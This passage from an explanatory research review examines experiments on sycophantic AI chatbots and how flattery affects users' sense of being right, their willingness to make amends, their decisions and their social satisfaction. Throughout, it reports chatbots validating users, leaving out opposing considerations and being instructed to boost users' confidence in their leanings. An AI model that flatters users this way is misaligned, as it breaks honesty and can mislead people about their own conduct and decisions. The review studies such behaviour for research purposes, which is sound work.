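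In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so many may have just repeated the verdict they had read.

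### Friendly tone, source labels and warnings

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave half of the replies the warm, casual tone of a close friend and the other half a neutral, machine-like tone. Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. Praise also had no obvious effect of its own in the number puzzle.

In another experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written them. These participants trusted the replies more, but flattery affected ratings about equally in both groups, so knowing that advice comes from a machine apparently does not protect people from its effect.

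More explicit warnings did little better. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with the same flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of them also read a line about harm to relationships and well-being. Both versions of this warning slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (d between 0.11 and 0.18), but did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

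The warnings may still help a little. The researchers decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, and for the feeling of being right, the confidence intervals for both explicit warnings include benefits of up to about 0.2. Even a benefit that large would cancel only about a third of the difference between the flattering and critical chatbots in the original live experiment.

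People don't discount the flattery, perhaps partly because it rarely sounds like flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), the chatbots seldom wrote that the user was "right" and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. In the preprint, 7% of people who talked to the flattering chatbot called it objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% who said so of the critical one.

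Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. Seeming objective could make flattery more persuasive. The influence could also run the other way, since people who have just accepted advice are likely to call it objective, and the researchers did not randomly assign how objective the adviser seemed.

### Distorted belief, changed motivation or justified reassurance?

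Suppose a woman feels guilty because she did not invite her brother to a small party. A chatbot tells her that keeping the party small was reasonable, and her rating of her own behaviour rises from 3 to 5. Her ratings would be the same whether her brother had merely assumed he would be invited or she had promised him an invitation and not told the chatbot. In the first case she has let go of guilt she didn't deserve, while in the second the chatbot has helped her excuse herself.

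For the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts in which a reasonable person could take either side. This was humane and left room for people to change their minds, but it also means nobody can say which of the 800 participants ended up with a less accurate view.

The imagined disputes provide better evidence of distortion because they come with an outside verdict, and the flattering replies moved people away from it. However, that verdict is only from the most popular comment on a Reddit post. The commenters had also heard just one side, and they may have been harsher than the families involved would have been.

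The repair ratings are also an imperfect measure of motivation, because all three statements are about what the participant *should* do. People can think they should apologize and never do it, or apologize without thinking they did anything wrong because they want a friend back. The ratings are therefore closer to a second judgement of fault than to an intention. To study motivation, researchers would have to ask what people plan to do and check weeks later whether they did it. Even then, fewer apologies would not always be a bad outcome, since someone who apologizes for everything may be better off hearing that a particular quarrel was not her fault.

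In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote a commentary on the study, argues that easy comfort has a downside because the friction of dealing with other people, though unpleasant, teaches us how to get along. This claim is plausible, but it concerns what happens over years, which a study of a single conversation cannot test.

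It would help if studies compared degrees of reassurance instead of comparing approval with condemnation. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to work and personal conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. An affirmative reply supports the user to a limited, socially appropriate extent, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies the user. About a thousand participants perceived the levels in the intended order and trusted replies between the two extremes most. A trial that randomly assigned people to these levels could show whether moderate support has the same effect on their judgement as excessive praise, though it could not show who deserved the support.

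Researchers can detect some self-serving distortion only by collecting accounts from both people in a conflict. Suppose two sisters have fallen out, and each says that 40% of the blame is her own. Their shares should add up to 100% but come to only 80%, so their errors must total at least 20 percentage points. Each then talks to a flattering chatbot and lowers her own share to 25%. The shares now add up to 50%, so the errors must total at least 50 points. Researchers can tell that the two accounts have become less consistent with each other without knowing who started the quarrel. Comparing accounts would not catch every error, because two accounts that add up to 100% could still both be wrong.

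### No increase in blame compared with a neutral chatbot

The comparison chatbot in the live experiment effectively told people that they had behaved badly, so the gap could come from the flattery, the criticism or both, as in the political experiments. Participants did not rate their conflict before the chat, so the results cannot separate the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

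Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot. They had the model revise its replies to remove any validating language. In their main study, a three-week trial, people who talked to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives. To test whether this was because the chatbot had turned them against their friends and relatives, the researchers ran a separate preregistered study with 1,099 participants. After one conversation, those who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

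This is a reasonably strong null result. If the participants were split evenly between two chatbots, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. It would probably have detected an effect of 0.25, and very probably one as large as the 0.6 that Cheng and colleagues found for people's sense of being in the right.

Both findings can be correct. Much of the gap in the earlier experiment may have come from the critical chatbot. The experiments also asked different questions, and a person can decide that he behaved well without deciding that his friend behaved badly. Alternatively, if people hear neutral replies as approval, both chatbots may have made them equally self-righteous, and comparing the two would show no difference. A group that rated its conflict twice without talking to a chatbot in between would help show how much each chatbot changed people's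 ratings.

In the live experiment, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this explains why flattered people were less willing to make amends. The null result for perspective-taking is evidence against the idea that flattery damages it, but criticism may still prompt it.

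People might not otherwise turn to a neutral chatbot, either. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the study's human standard of comparison. Meng objects that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). For example, a friend who hears about the party may well take the woman's side before hearing the whole story.

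Meng's point applies mainly to the study's figures on how often chatbots side with users. When 11 models gave an explicit verdict on what someone had done or planned to do, they endorsed it about 87% of the time, compared with 39% for human advisers, who were newspaper columnists and strangers on the internet. In their published reply, Cheng and colleagues defend strangers as a sensible standard because people often expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often. For measuring harm, the more relevant comparison is what the person would have done without the chatbot, whether that was talking to a friend or telling nobody.

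### Testing how people respond to contrary evidence

How right people feel after telling one side of a story is a poor measure of their capacity for self-correction, which shows only when they receive good contrary evidence. The live experiment came close to testing that capacity. At the end, the researchers told every participant that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned for the experiment and was not a real judgement. If the researchers had then collected one more rating, they could have seen who was able to set that opinion aside.

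The bias against disconfirmatory evidence task is a more general test, which Todd Woodward, Steffen Moritz and their colleagues developed to study delusions in schizophrenia. Participants read three sentences about a situation, one at a time, and after each one rate how plausible several explanations are, for instance from 0 to 10. The first sentence might be "Maria has not answered her brother's invitation." The explanations could be that she is angry with him, that she is busy at work, that she is in hospital, or that she has forgotten how to read. The second sentence might be "Her phone has been off since Friday," and the third "A nurse has called her brother."

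The explanations about anger and work are "lures", which look likely at first and unlikely by the end. The hospital explanation is true, and the last is absurd, which helps identify people who are not paying attention or who will accept anything. The main score is how far the ratings of the lures fall. Someone whose rating for anger falls from 7 after the first sentence to 5 after the third shows more of the bias than someone whose rating falls from 7 to 1. Researchers also score the rise in the rating of the true explanation, to check whether the person is slow to accept all new evidence or only evidence against an idea they favour.

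Researchers need to adjust for the first rating, because a lure that starts at 2 can fall by only two points. A bigger problem for chatbot studies is that participants have no personal stake in Maria. A participant may easily give up the idea that she is angry and still refuse to reconsider his own quarrel. A better version for these studies would use the participant's own conflict and present the other person's account in three instalments.

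### How much weight do people give to advice?

Another method measures how far people move towards someone else's opinion. The participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance the participant moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that two towns are 100 miles apart. An adviser says 140, and she changes her answer to 110. Her weight is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way toward the adviser's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Researchers average the weights over many questions. They leave out questions where the advice matches the first estimate, because the formula would divide by zero. They also often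 set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the adviser is. If two people's errors are independent and do not lean in either direction, the best weight for the advice is the participant's squared typical error divided by the sum of both people's squared typical errors. If the woman and her adviser are both usually off by about 20 miles, the best weight is 400/800, or 0.5, and she gave the advice too little weight. If the adviser is usually off by 40 miles, the best weight is 400/2,000, or 0.2, and the weight she gave was about right. People tend to give advice less weight than would make their answers most accurate.

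In a chatbot study, participants could do this task after a flattering or a neutral conversation, with some advisers who have a good record and some who have a poor one. If participants gave less weight to advice overall, they might be stubborn or sensibly more cautious. It would be more worrying if they stopped giving the good advisers more weight than the poor ones, or gave less weight to people's advice while still accepting the chatbot's.

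The method needs a numerical answer, so participants could estimate how many of 100 strangers would side with them after hearing both accounts of a quarrel. They would then see a mediator's estimate and answer again. Researchers could recruit the strangers and count how many side with each participant. The count would not settle who was morally right, but comparing it with participants' estimates would show whether people flattered by an AI had become worse at judging how their behaviour looks to others.

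### Choosing to hear the other side

People can also avoid correction by never looking for contrary evidence. To measure this, researchers ask participants for an opinion or a provisional decision, then let them choose articles to read from a list with short summaries. Half the articles support the participant's view and half oppose it. The usual score is the number of supporting articles chosen minus the number of opposing ones, so someone who picks four supporting articles and one opposing article scores 3. A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found a moderate overall preference for information that agreed with participants' views (d = 0.36).

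The choice is more revealing when money is at stake. In a 2017 study by Jeremy Frimer, Linda Skitka and Matt Motyl, Americans could read their own side's arguments on same-sex marriage for a chance to win $7, or the other side's for a chance to win $10. Nearly two-thirds gave up the chance at $10 to read their own side's arguments.

After a chat about a quarrel, the equivalent would be a choice between a letter from someone who agrees with the participant and one from someone who takes the other person's side. A flattering chatbot could plausibly affect this choice, because Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found in another experiment that after discussing a problem with a flattering chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough than after discussing it with a neutral one (d = 0.26). But the score needs careful interpretation, because a woman who has listened to her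 brother's complaints for a month would learn little from a letter taking his side, and a man may read the opposing letter only to find mistakes in it. Researchers should therefore also record whether those who read the opposing letter change their minds.

### Questionnaires on humility and open-mindedness

Self-report scales are the cheapest option. Some measure intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong. Mark Leary and colleagues' scale has six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", which people rate from 1 (not at all like me) to 5 (very much like me), and the score is the average rating. A longer scale by Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse has 22 statements, also rated from 1 to 5, in four groups: keeping one's ego out of disagreements, openness to revising one's views, respect for other people's views, and lack of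 intellectual overconfidence.

Scales of actively open-minded thinking instead measure what people believe good thinking requires. A common short version, by Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers, has seven statements rated from 1 to 7. Some favour revising beliefs, such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs", and others oppose it, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Scorers subtract ratings of the second kind from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all seven.

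Like the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, these scales can miss someone who is humble in general but won't reconsider their view of one quarrel. On the open-mindedness scale, people can also sincerely endorse a standard they do not meet. Flattery could push scores in the wrong direction. If a chatbot tells a man that questioning himself takes unusual maturity, he may rate himself as more humble while becoming surer that his wife was to blame.

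Rick Hoyle, Leary and colleagues developed a version that asks about humility on one named topic. Researchers could use the participant's conflict as the topic, ask the questions before and after the chat, and compare the answers with what the participant does after receiving the other person's account.

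## Thirty decisions in which AI advice moderated choices

People can change how they rate a policy or a quarrel without changing what they do. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University compared the choices of people who had consulted a chatbot with those of people who had not. Most of the choices involved money. The chatbot tended to take the user's side, but on average users made more moderate choices after talking to it.

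The researchers recruited 1,510 Americans through Prolific in March 2026. They took thirty decision problems from another team's earlier study, so they could not pick problems that suited a particular result. Each participant faced ten. In one task, people split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, estimated a tax bill, or chose how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each. In 24 of the thirty tasks, the choice could affect real payments, because the researchers picked one of each participant's tasks at random and carried out the decision.

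After reading a problem and answering two comprehension questions, participants pressed one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to choose straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more flattering one first. Everyone did three or four tasks in each condition. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were instructed to hold a friendly conversation about the decision. The more flattering one had one further instruction: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." A ready-made opening message described the problem and the participant's leaning, and participants edited it in about 14% of conversations. The average chat lasted three minutes.

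### How far the chatbot took the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that bear on the thirty decisions. For example, extra pay is a reason to do more counting jobs, and boredom is a reason to do fewer. They then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to mark which considerations the chatbot had raised in each conversation. Human assistants checked 160 conversations, and their judgements matched the model's 79% of the time, more often than they matched each other's (73%).

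| | Chance of raising a supporting consideration | Chance of raising an opposing consideration | Supporting share of those raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 40% | 26% | 62% |
| More flattering chatbot | 45% | 15% | 77% |

The first two columns are approximate and come from the paper's regression results. The ordinary chatbot's average tilt is about half the 29 percentage points the paper reports, because the paper's figure adds the tilt towards people leaning one way to the tilt towards people leaning the other way. The extra instruction worked mainly by removing objections, since the flattering chatbot raised only slightly more supporting points than the ordinary one.

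The ordinary chatbot was fairly typical of current models. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning in their first replies, but about two-thirds did so less strongly than the ordinary chatbot.

### Polarisation on a scale from 0 to 100

Conlon and Schwardmann define polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. In one of their tasks, people rate their support, from 0 to 100, for a policy that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Suppose people leaning towards the policy give it an average of 65 without a chatbot, and people leaning against it give it 39, a gap of 26 points. After talking to a chatbot, comparable supporters average 62 and comparable opponents 42, a gap of 20 points. If the standard deviation of the answers is 25, polarisation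 has changed by (20 − 26)/25, or −0.24 standard deviations.

The actual average change across the thirty tasks was close to this, at −0.22 standard deviations (confidence interval about −0.28 to −0.15). Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Both groups moved by roughly the same amount. With the more flattering chatbot, the change was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

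This measure does not require a correct answer, so it is useful for decisions about generosity or risk. However, a smaller gap is not always an improvement, because the best choice may lie near one end of the scale.

The measure also provides little information about individuals, since participants indicated their leaning with a button rather than a number. In the example, the supporters' average would fall from 65 to 62 if everyone dropped by three points, or if nine people in ten dropped by four points and the tenth rose by six. In the second case, the average would hide the people whose support rose, who are the ones researchers studying belief distortion need to identify.

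### Kinds of decision, and what experts expected

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of these the change was at least marginally significant. It widened to a comparable degree only in how much people would pay for coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also asked 249 experts, including economists, psychologists and computer scientists, to forecast the effect. They sent one invitation, *Expert survey on AI and decision-making* (2026), on 13 April, almost four weeks after the experiment ended but before the paper appeared. The data had therefore been collected when the experts made their forecasts, but the results were not yet public. About 82% of the experts expected the chatbot to widen the gap, and only 10% expected it to narrow it by as much as it did. A smaller group of 110 experts also made forecasts for individual tasks.

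| Kind of task | Change in these tasks | Change in all other tasks | Average forecast for these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | −0.07 | −0.16 | +0.13 |
| Objective (with a correct answer) | −0.18 | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| Strategic | −0.12 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Complex | −0.15 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| All thirty | −0.14 | | +0.08 |

The overall change is smaller here because, in the three tasks with only two options, the researchers replaced the choice with a rating of how sure people were that one option was right. Most people who lean towards one of two options will choose it even without a chatbot, so a chatbot can change their choice more than it can reinforce it. This makes −0.14 a more cautious estimate of the moderating effect than −0.22.

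The differences between kinds of task were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the chatbot moderated choices of every kind, as the paper's abstract suggests it did. Neither the moral nor the strategic tasks showed a significant change on their own. The confidence interval for moral tasks runs from about −0.21 to +0.07, so moral choices may not have moderated at all. With the more flattering chatbot, the gap in moral tasks grew by 0.08, which could also be due to chance.

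The experts assumed the chatbot was sycophantic when they made their forecasts, and some may have imagined one more flattering than the ordinary chatbot. That would not fully explain their errors, because even the more flattering chatbot left the overall gap roughly unchanged. Nearly three-quarters of the few experts who expected moderation forecast more of it from a sycophantic chatbot than from a neutral one, but more flattery produced less moderation. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would moderate choices and that its sycophancy would weaken that effect.

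### How an adviser who favours your side can moderate you

Suppose a woman is leaning towards doing many counting jobs. She has already thought of the pay, how easy the work is, and her skill at counting. The chatbot mentions all three, and adds that the work may strain her eyes and that she can't back out later. Three of its five points support her leaning, but both new points are reasons to do fewer jobs. If she had already given the familiar points their proper weight, she should now be less inclined to do many jobs.

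In one similar conversation, the chatbot agreed that extra jobs would bring in more money but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. When the participant pointed out that there was no way to back out, the chatbot recommended a number the participant was sure of finishing. The participant, who had leaned towards doing more, committed to ten jobs of a possible twenty. By contrast, the most sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations never passed on an unwelcome fact if it had a welcome one.

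Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two further reasons. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and people may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, as employers discount glowing references. The experiment did not test either idea directly.

The evidence that the chatbot's information mattered is better. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which would be hard to explain if the chatbot had only confused them. The balance of supporting and opposing points also predicted people's choices better than ratings of agreement or flattery did. This fits the number puzzle and the political experiments, where examples and facts affected beliefs more than praise did.

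Extra time to think could also account for part of the ordinary chatbot's effect, because people in the comparison group chose without a three-minute pause. It can't explain why the two chatbots had different effects, since their conversations were equally long. A group that spent three minutes writing down its own reasons would help to separate the effect of extra time from the effect of talking to the chatbot.

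### Why other experiments found entrenchment

Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made political opinions more extreme, and Cheng and colleagues found that they made people more certain they were in the right. These results differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's partly because both teams told their chatbots to take the user's side. In the political experiments, GPT-4o without such instructions did not significantly increase extremity. The comparison groups also differed, since Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no conversation.

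The instruction to flatter can't be the whole explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann's more flattering chatbot did not push choices apart either. After each decision, participants also rated how sure they were that the best choice lay on a particular side of a threshold, such as giving the stranger more than half of the money. The flattering chatbot did push the two groups' ratings apart, by 0.12 standard deviations, while their choices stayed about as far apart as without a chatbot. A study that measured only choices would have missed this effect, while readers of one that measured only confidence might have expected a change in behaviour that did not occur.

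Both chatbots also made people more certain that their final choice was about right. In the tasks without a correct answer, certainty rose by 0.12 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.19 with the flattering one. In the tasks with a correct answer, the flattering chatbot raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary one did, but its benefit for accuracy was smaller and less reliable. This may indicate overconfidence, though the difference in accuracy between the two chatbots could be due to chance. Participants estimated how likely it was that the best answer lay within a narrow range around their choice. For the tasks with a correct answer, comparing these estimates with how often the answer fell in that range would measure calibration directly.

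Familiarity with the problem may also matter. Participants had first seen each problem only minutes before, and few would have considered their views on a fishing game part of their identity. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years has already heard most of the objections a chatbot could raise. The moderating effect was nearly twice as large when people had initially misunderstood the task (−0.36 against −0.19), which would fit with the chatbot helping most where people knew least, but the difference was not significant.

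A larger experiment on policy questions complicates this explanation. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans either discuss policy proposals with one of six ordinary models or chat about travel instead. The policy conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Half of the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, on which few people have long-held convictions. If familiarity were the main reason, opinions should have converged at least on these topics, but the spread grew by about the same amount there.

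The two experiments also measured polarisation differently. Hewitt and colleagues used the standard deviation of everyone's opinions, which can rise even when opposing groups move closer together. In the inflation policy example, the average opinions of supporters and opponents could move from 65 and 39 to 62 and 42 while individual opinions spread more widely around those averages. Applying both measures to the same data would show how much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from the choice of measure.

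### Long use and people who want agreement

Each participant had six or seven conversations in about an hour, and the moderating effect did not weaken from the first five tasks to the last five. But each conversation was about a new problem, whereas the simulated spirals built up over many rounds on a single question. A three-minute chat about a one-off decision gives a spiral almost no time to develop. Testing for spirals requires repeated conversations, such as those in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and preferably ones that return to the same belief.

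The results are somewhat reassuring about people who use chatbots heavily. Participants who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more (−0.26) than those who used it less (−0.10). Those who used AI for personal advice moderated their choices at least as much as others did. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic AI.

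Still, people who use AI for advice are not necessarily looking for validation, and the experiment gave participants little chance to seek it. The researchers chose the topics, and the ready-made opening message described the problem fairly neutrally. A man who wants to hear that he should leave his job can leave out his debts, ignore the chatbot's warnings, and start a new chat if he dislikes the answer. If such people are a small minority, their choices could become more extreme while the average choice moved towards the middle.

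Identifying them would require measuring how much each person values agreement. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) is a registered trial with 800 Americans that includes such a measure. Participants answer thirty multiple-choice questions and, after each, rate an AI answer that may agree or disagree with theirs and may be right or wrong. Half of them learn the correct answer before rating, so a high rating for an AI answer that repeats their mistake would suggest that they value agreement even when they know the answer is wrong. Participants also predict their score on ten final questions. Comparing these predictions with the actual scores could show whether people who see more agreement with their mistakes become worse at judging their own performance.

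## A three-week trial of repeated conversations

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually come back, and an effect too small to notice in one conversation could add up over many. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in early 2026 by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Compared with the neutral chatbot, three weeks of flattery made no detectable difference to people's intellectual humility, how they rated themselves against the average person, or how certain they felt. It did leave them slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

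### Twelve conversations about doubtful decisions

Participants who used a chatbot had four conversations a week, each of 7 to 20 turns. They chose each topic from a list of 16 situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers wanted topics on which uncritical approval could do real damage.

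All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The flattering one supported the user's views, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The researchers made the third one challenging by inserting a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask it to criticize flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

After every session, participants rated how certain they felt about their perspective, how well the chatbot had understood them, how helpful it was and how they felt. Each week, they also answered questions about their social lives and whether they would rather take a personal problem to the chatbot or to close friends and family. The researchers measured humility, self-ratings and the feeling of being understood by other people only twice, before and after the three weeks. The group without a chatbot completed only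 those two surveys.

For the outcomes measured twice, the researchers predicted each person's final score from their group and starting score, so that they were comparing people who had started at the same level. For the repeated ratings, they used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates how much the groups differ and whether that difference grows over time. It also accounts for each person's typical level, so that a habit of giving high ratings isn't mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

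About 16% of the people who used a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions, and the rate was similar for all three chatbots. The researchers kept these people in the analysis using a method that assumes their recorded answers explain why they left. That assumption would fail if, for example, some users quit because of a change that the surveys had not yet recorded.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

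A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. A confidence interval distinguishes these possibilities, and it can often be reconstructed from an effect size and its p-value. For self-ratings against the average person, d was 0.06 and p was 0.263. That p-value corresponds to an estimate 1.12 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.06/1.12, or 0.054. The 95% confidence interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.054, or about −0.05 to 0.17.

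The method doesn't work for humility, because the d of 0.01 is rounded and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The group sizes allow a more cautious estimate. If the four groups were equal, each started with 341 people, and about 287 in each chatbot group finished. The standard error of a difference between two groups of that size is √(2/287), or 0.083, which gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The real interval is probably narrower, because adjusting for starting scores removes some of the noise.

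| Flattering compared with neutral chatbot | d | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | −0.15 to 0.17 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | −0.23 to 0.07 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.03 |

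The humility result therefore makes even a small average loss (0.2) unlikely, though not a loss of 0.1. Much the same is true of self-ratings against the average person, which had risen after a single flattering conversation in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The results may differ because those experiments compared flattery with a chat about pets rather than with a neutral chatbot, or because the inflation doesn't last. The result was less clear when participants compared themselves with particular people in their lives, and a small effect there remains quite possible.

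The null result for certainty is the weakest because the paper gives no effect size for it. With about 340 people in a group, a difference as large as roughly d = 0.15 can be non-significant, and its confidence interval would then extend to about 0.3. In a separate study of single conversations with 391 people, participants said the flattering chatbot gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next than the neutral one did (d = 0.39). But they were rating the support they had received, and someone can feel well supported without becoming surer of their view.

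Participants with the flattering chatbot were more certain than those with the challenging one. The same thing happened with political opinions and personal quarrels, where flattery seemed to have a large effect when compared with criticism. Its effect on certainty is hard to detect when the comparison is a neutral chatbot. However, that comparison can't reveal a harm that all chatbots share. If three weeks of talking through one's problems with any chatbot made people less humble, humility would have fallen in both the flattering and neutral groups, and only a comparison with the group that had no chatbot would show it.

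### Less satisfied with other people

The effect on social satisfaction was small, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. Participants did not spend measurably less time with others (d = −0.03). Random assignment should have given both groups equally good friends, so flattery must have changed either how people judged their friends or how the conversations with those friends went.

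It would be a stretch to call this drop in satisfaction a distorted belief. Nobody can say that 5.70 was the correct level, and a person who has just enjoyed being understood may reasonably become less satisfied with how her brother listens. The researchers explain the drop similarly. Flattered participants felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop. This is only an association, because the researchers did not assign anyone to feel understood.

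Flattery also narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). The flattering chatbot's advice was more self-focused than the neutral one's. The narrower gap matters for self-correction because a woman who takes her doubts about a friendship to such a chatbot instead of her sister loses someone who might have told her she was wrong. The trial measured people's inclinations but did not measure whether anyone missed out on being corrected.

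### Certain about what?

Participants discussed different problems on different days, such as a friendship and then their sleep, so their certainty ratings referred to different problems. Average certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks, but this is weak evidence of whether any one belief hardened. For example, a man might have become certain in the second session that he was right to cut off his father. By the fourth session he would have been rating his certainty about something else, and no later survey would have measured his certainty about that decision again.

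None of the tasks had a known answer, so the trial measured neither accuracy nor calibration. The humility questionnaire is the closest it came to measuring self-correction, but like other such scales it can miss stubbornness about a particular decision. Ibrahim and colleagues included it because feeling understood by another person tends to make people humbler, and they wanted to know whether feeling understood by a chatbot would do the same. They interpreted the d of 0.01 as showing no such benefit. The result is also mildly reassuring about belief distortion, because the questionnaire showed no harm either.

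People's behaviour can also change when their self-reports do not. In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial at Google DeepMind by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Participants with these chatbots did not report disclosing more about themselves, but the number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster from day to day than in the group whose chatbot had no personal information.

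### What other long trials measured

Most other trials that followed chatbot users for weeks were about loneliness, dependence or well-being. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of topic in a joint OpenAI and MIT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, contributed two large trials: *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), with 2,028 British adults, and *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), with 2,302. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) studied chatbots that play the part of a friend, as did a trial with 296 Canadian students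 described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

| Trial | Period | Main comparison | Belief outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | Flattering, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Humility, self-ratings, certainty |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks, daily | Text or voice; type of topic | None, apart from trust in the chatbot |
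| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | Warmer or colder chatbot; memory or none | Whether AI is conscious; views on policy |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or talk about hobbies | None |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days, daily | Chatbot with or without personal information | None, but a test of accepting bad suggestions |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 3 weeks, daily | Companion chatbot or word games | None reported, apart from views of the chatbot |
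| UBC | 2 weeks, daily | Chatbot friend, fellow student or journal | None reported |

The OpenAI and MIT trial is the best known of these, but it provides little evidence about belief. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have come first. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without one. At the end, Fang and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, and those who trusted it more were more dependent on it. The trial did not test whether that trust was deserved, which is a question of calibration.

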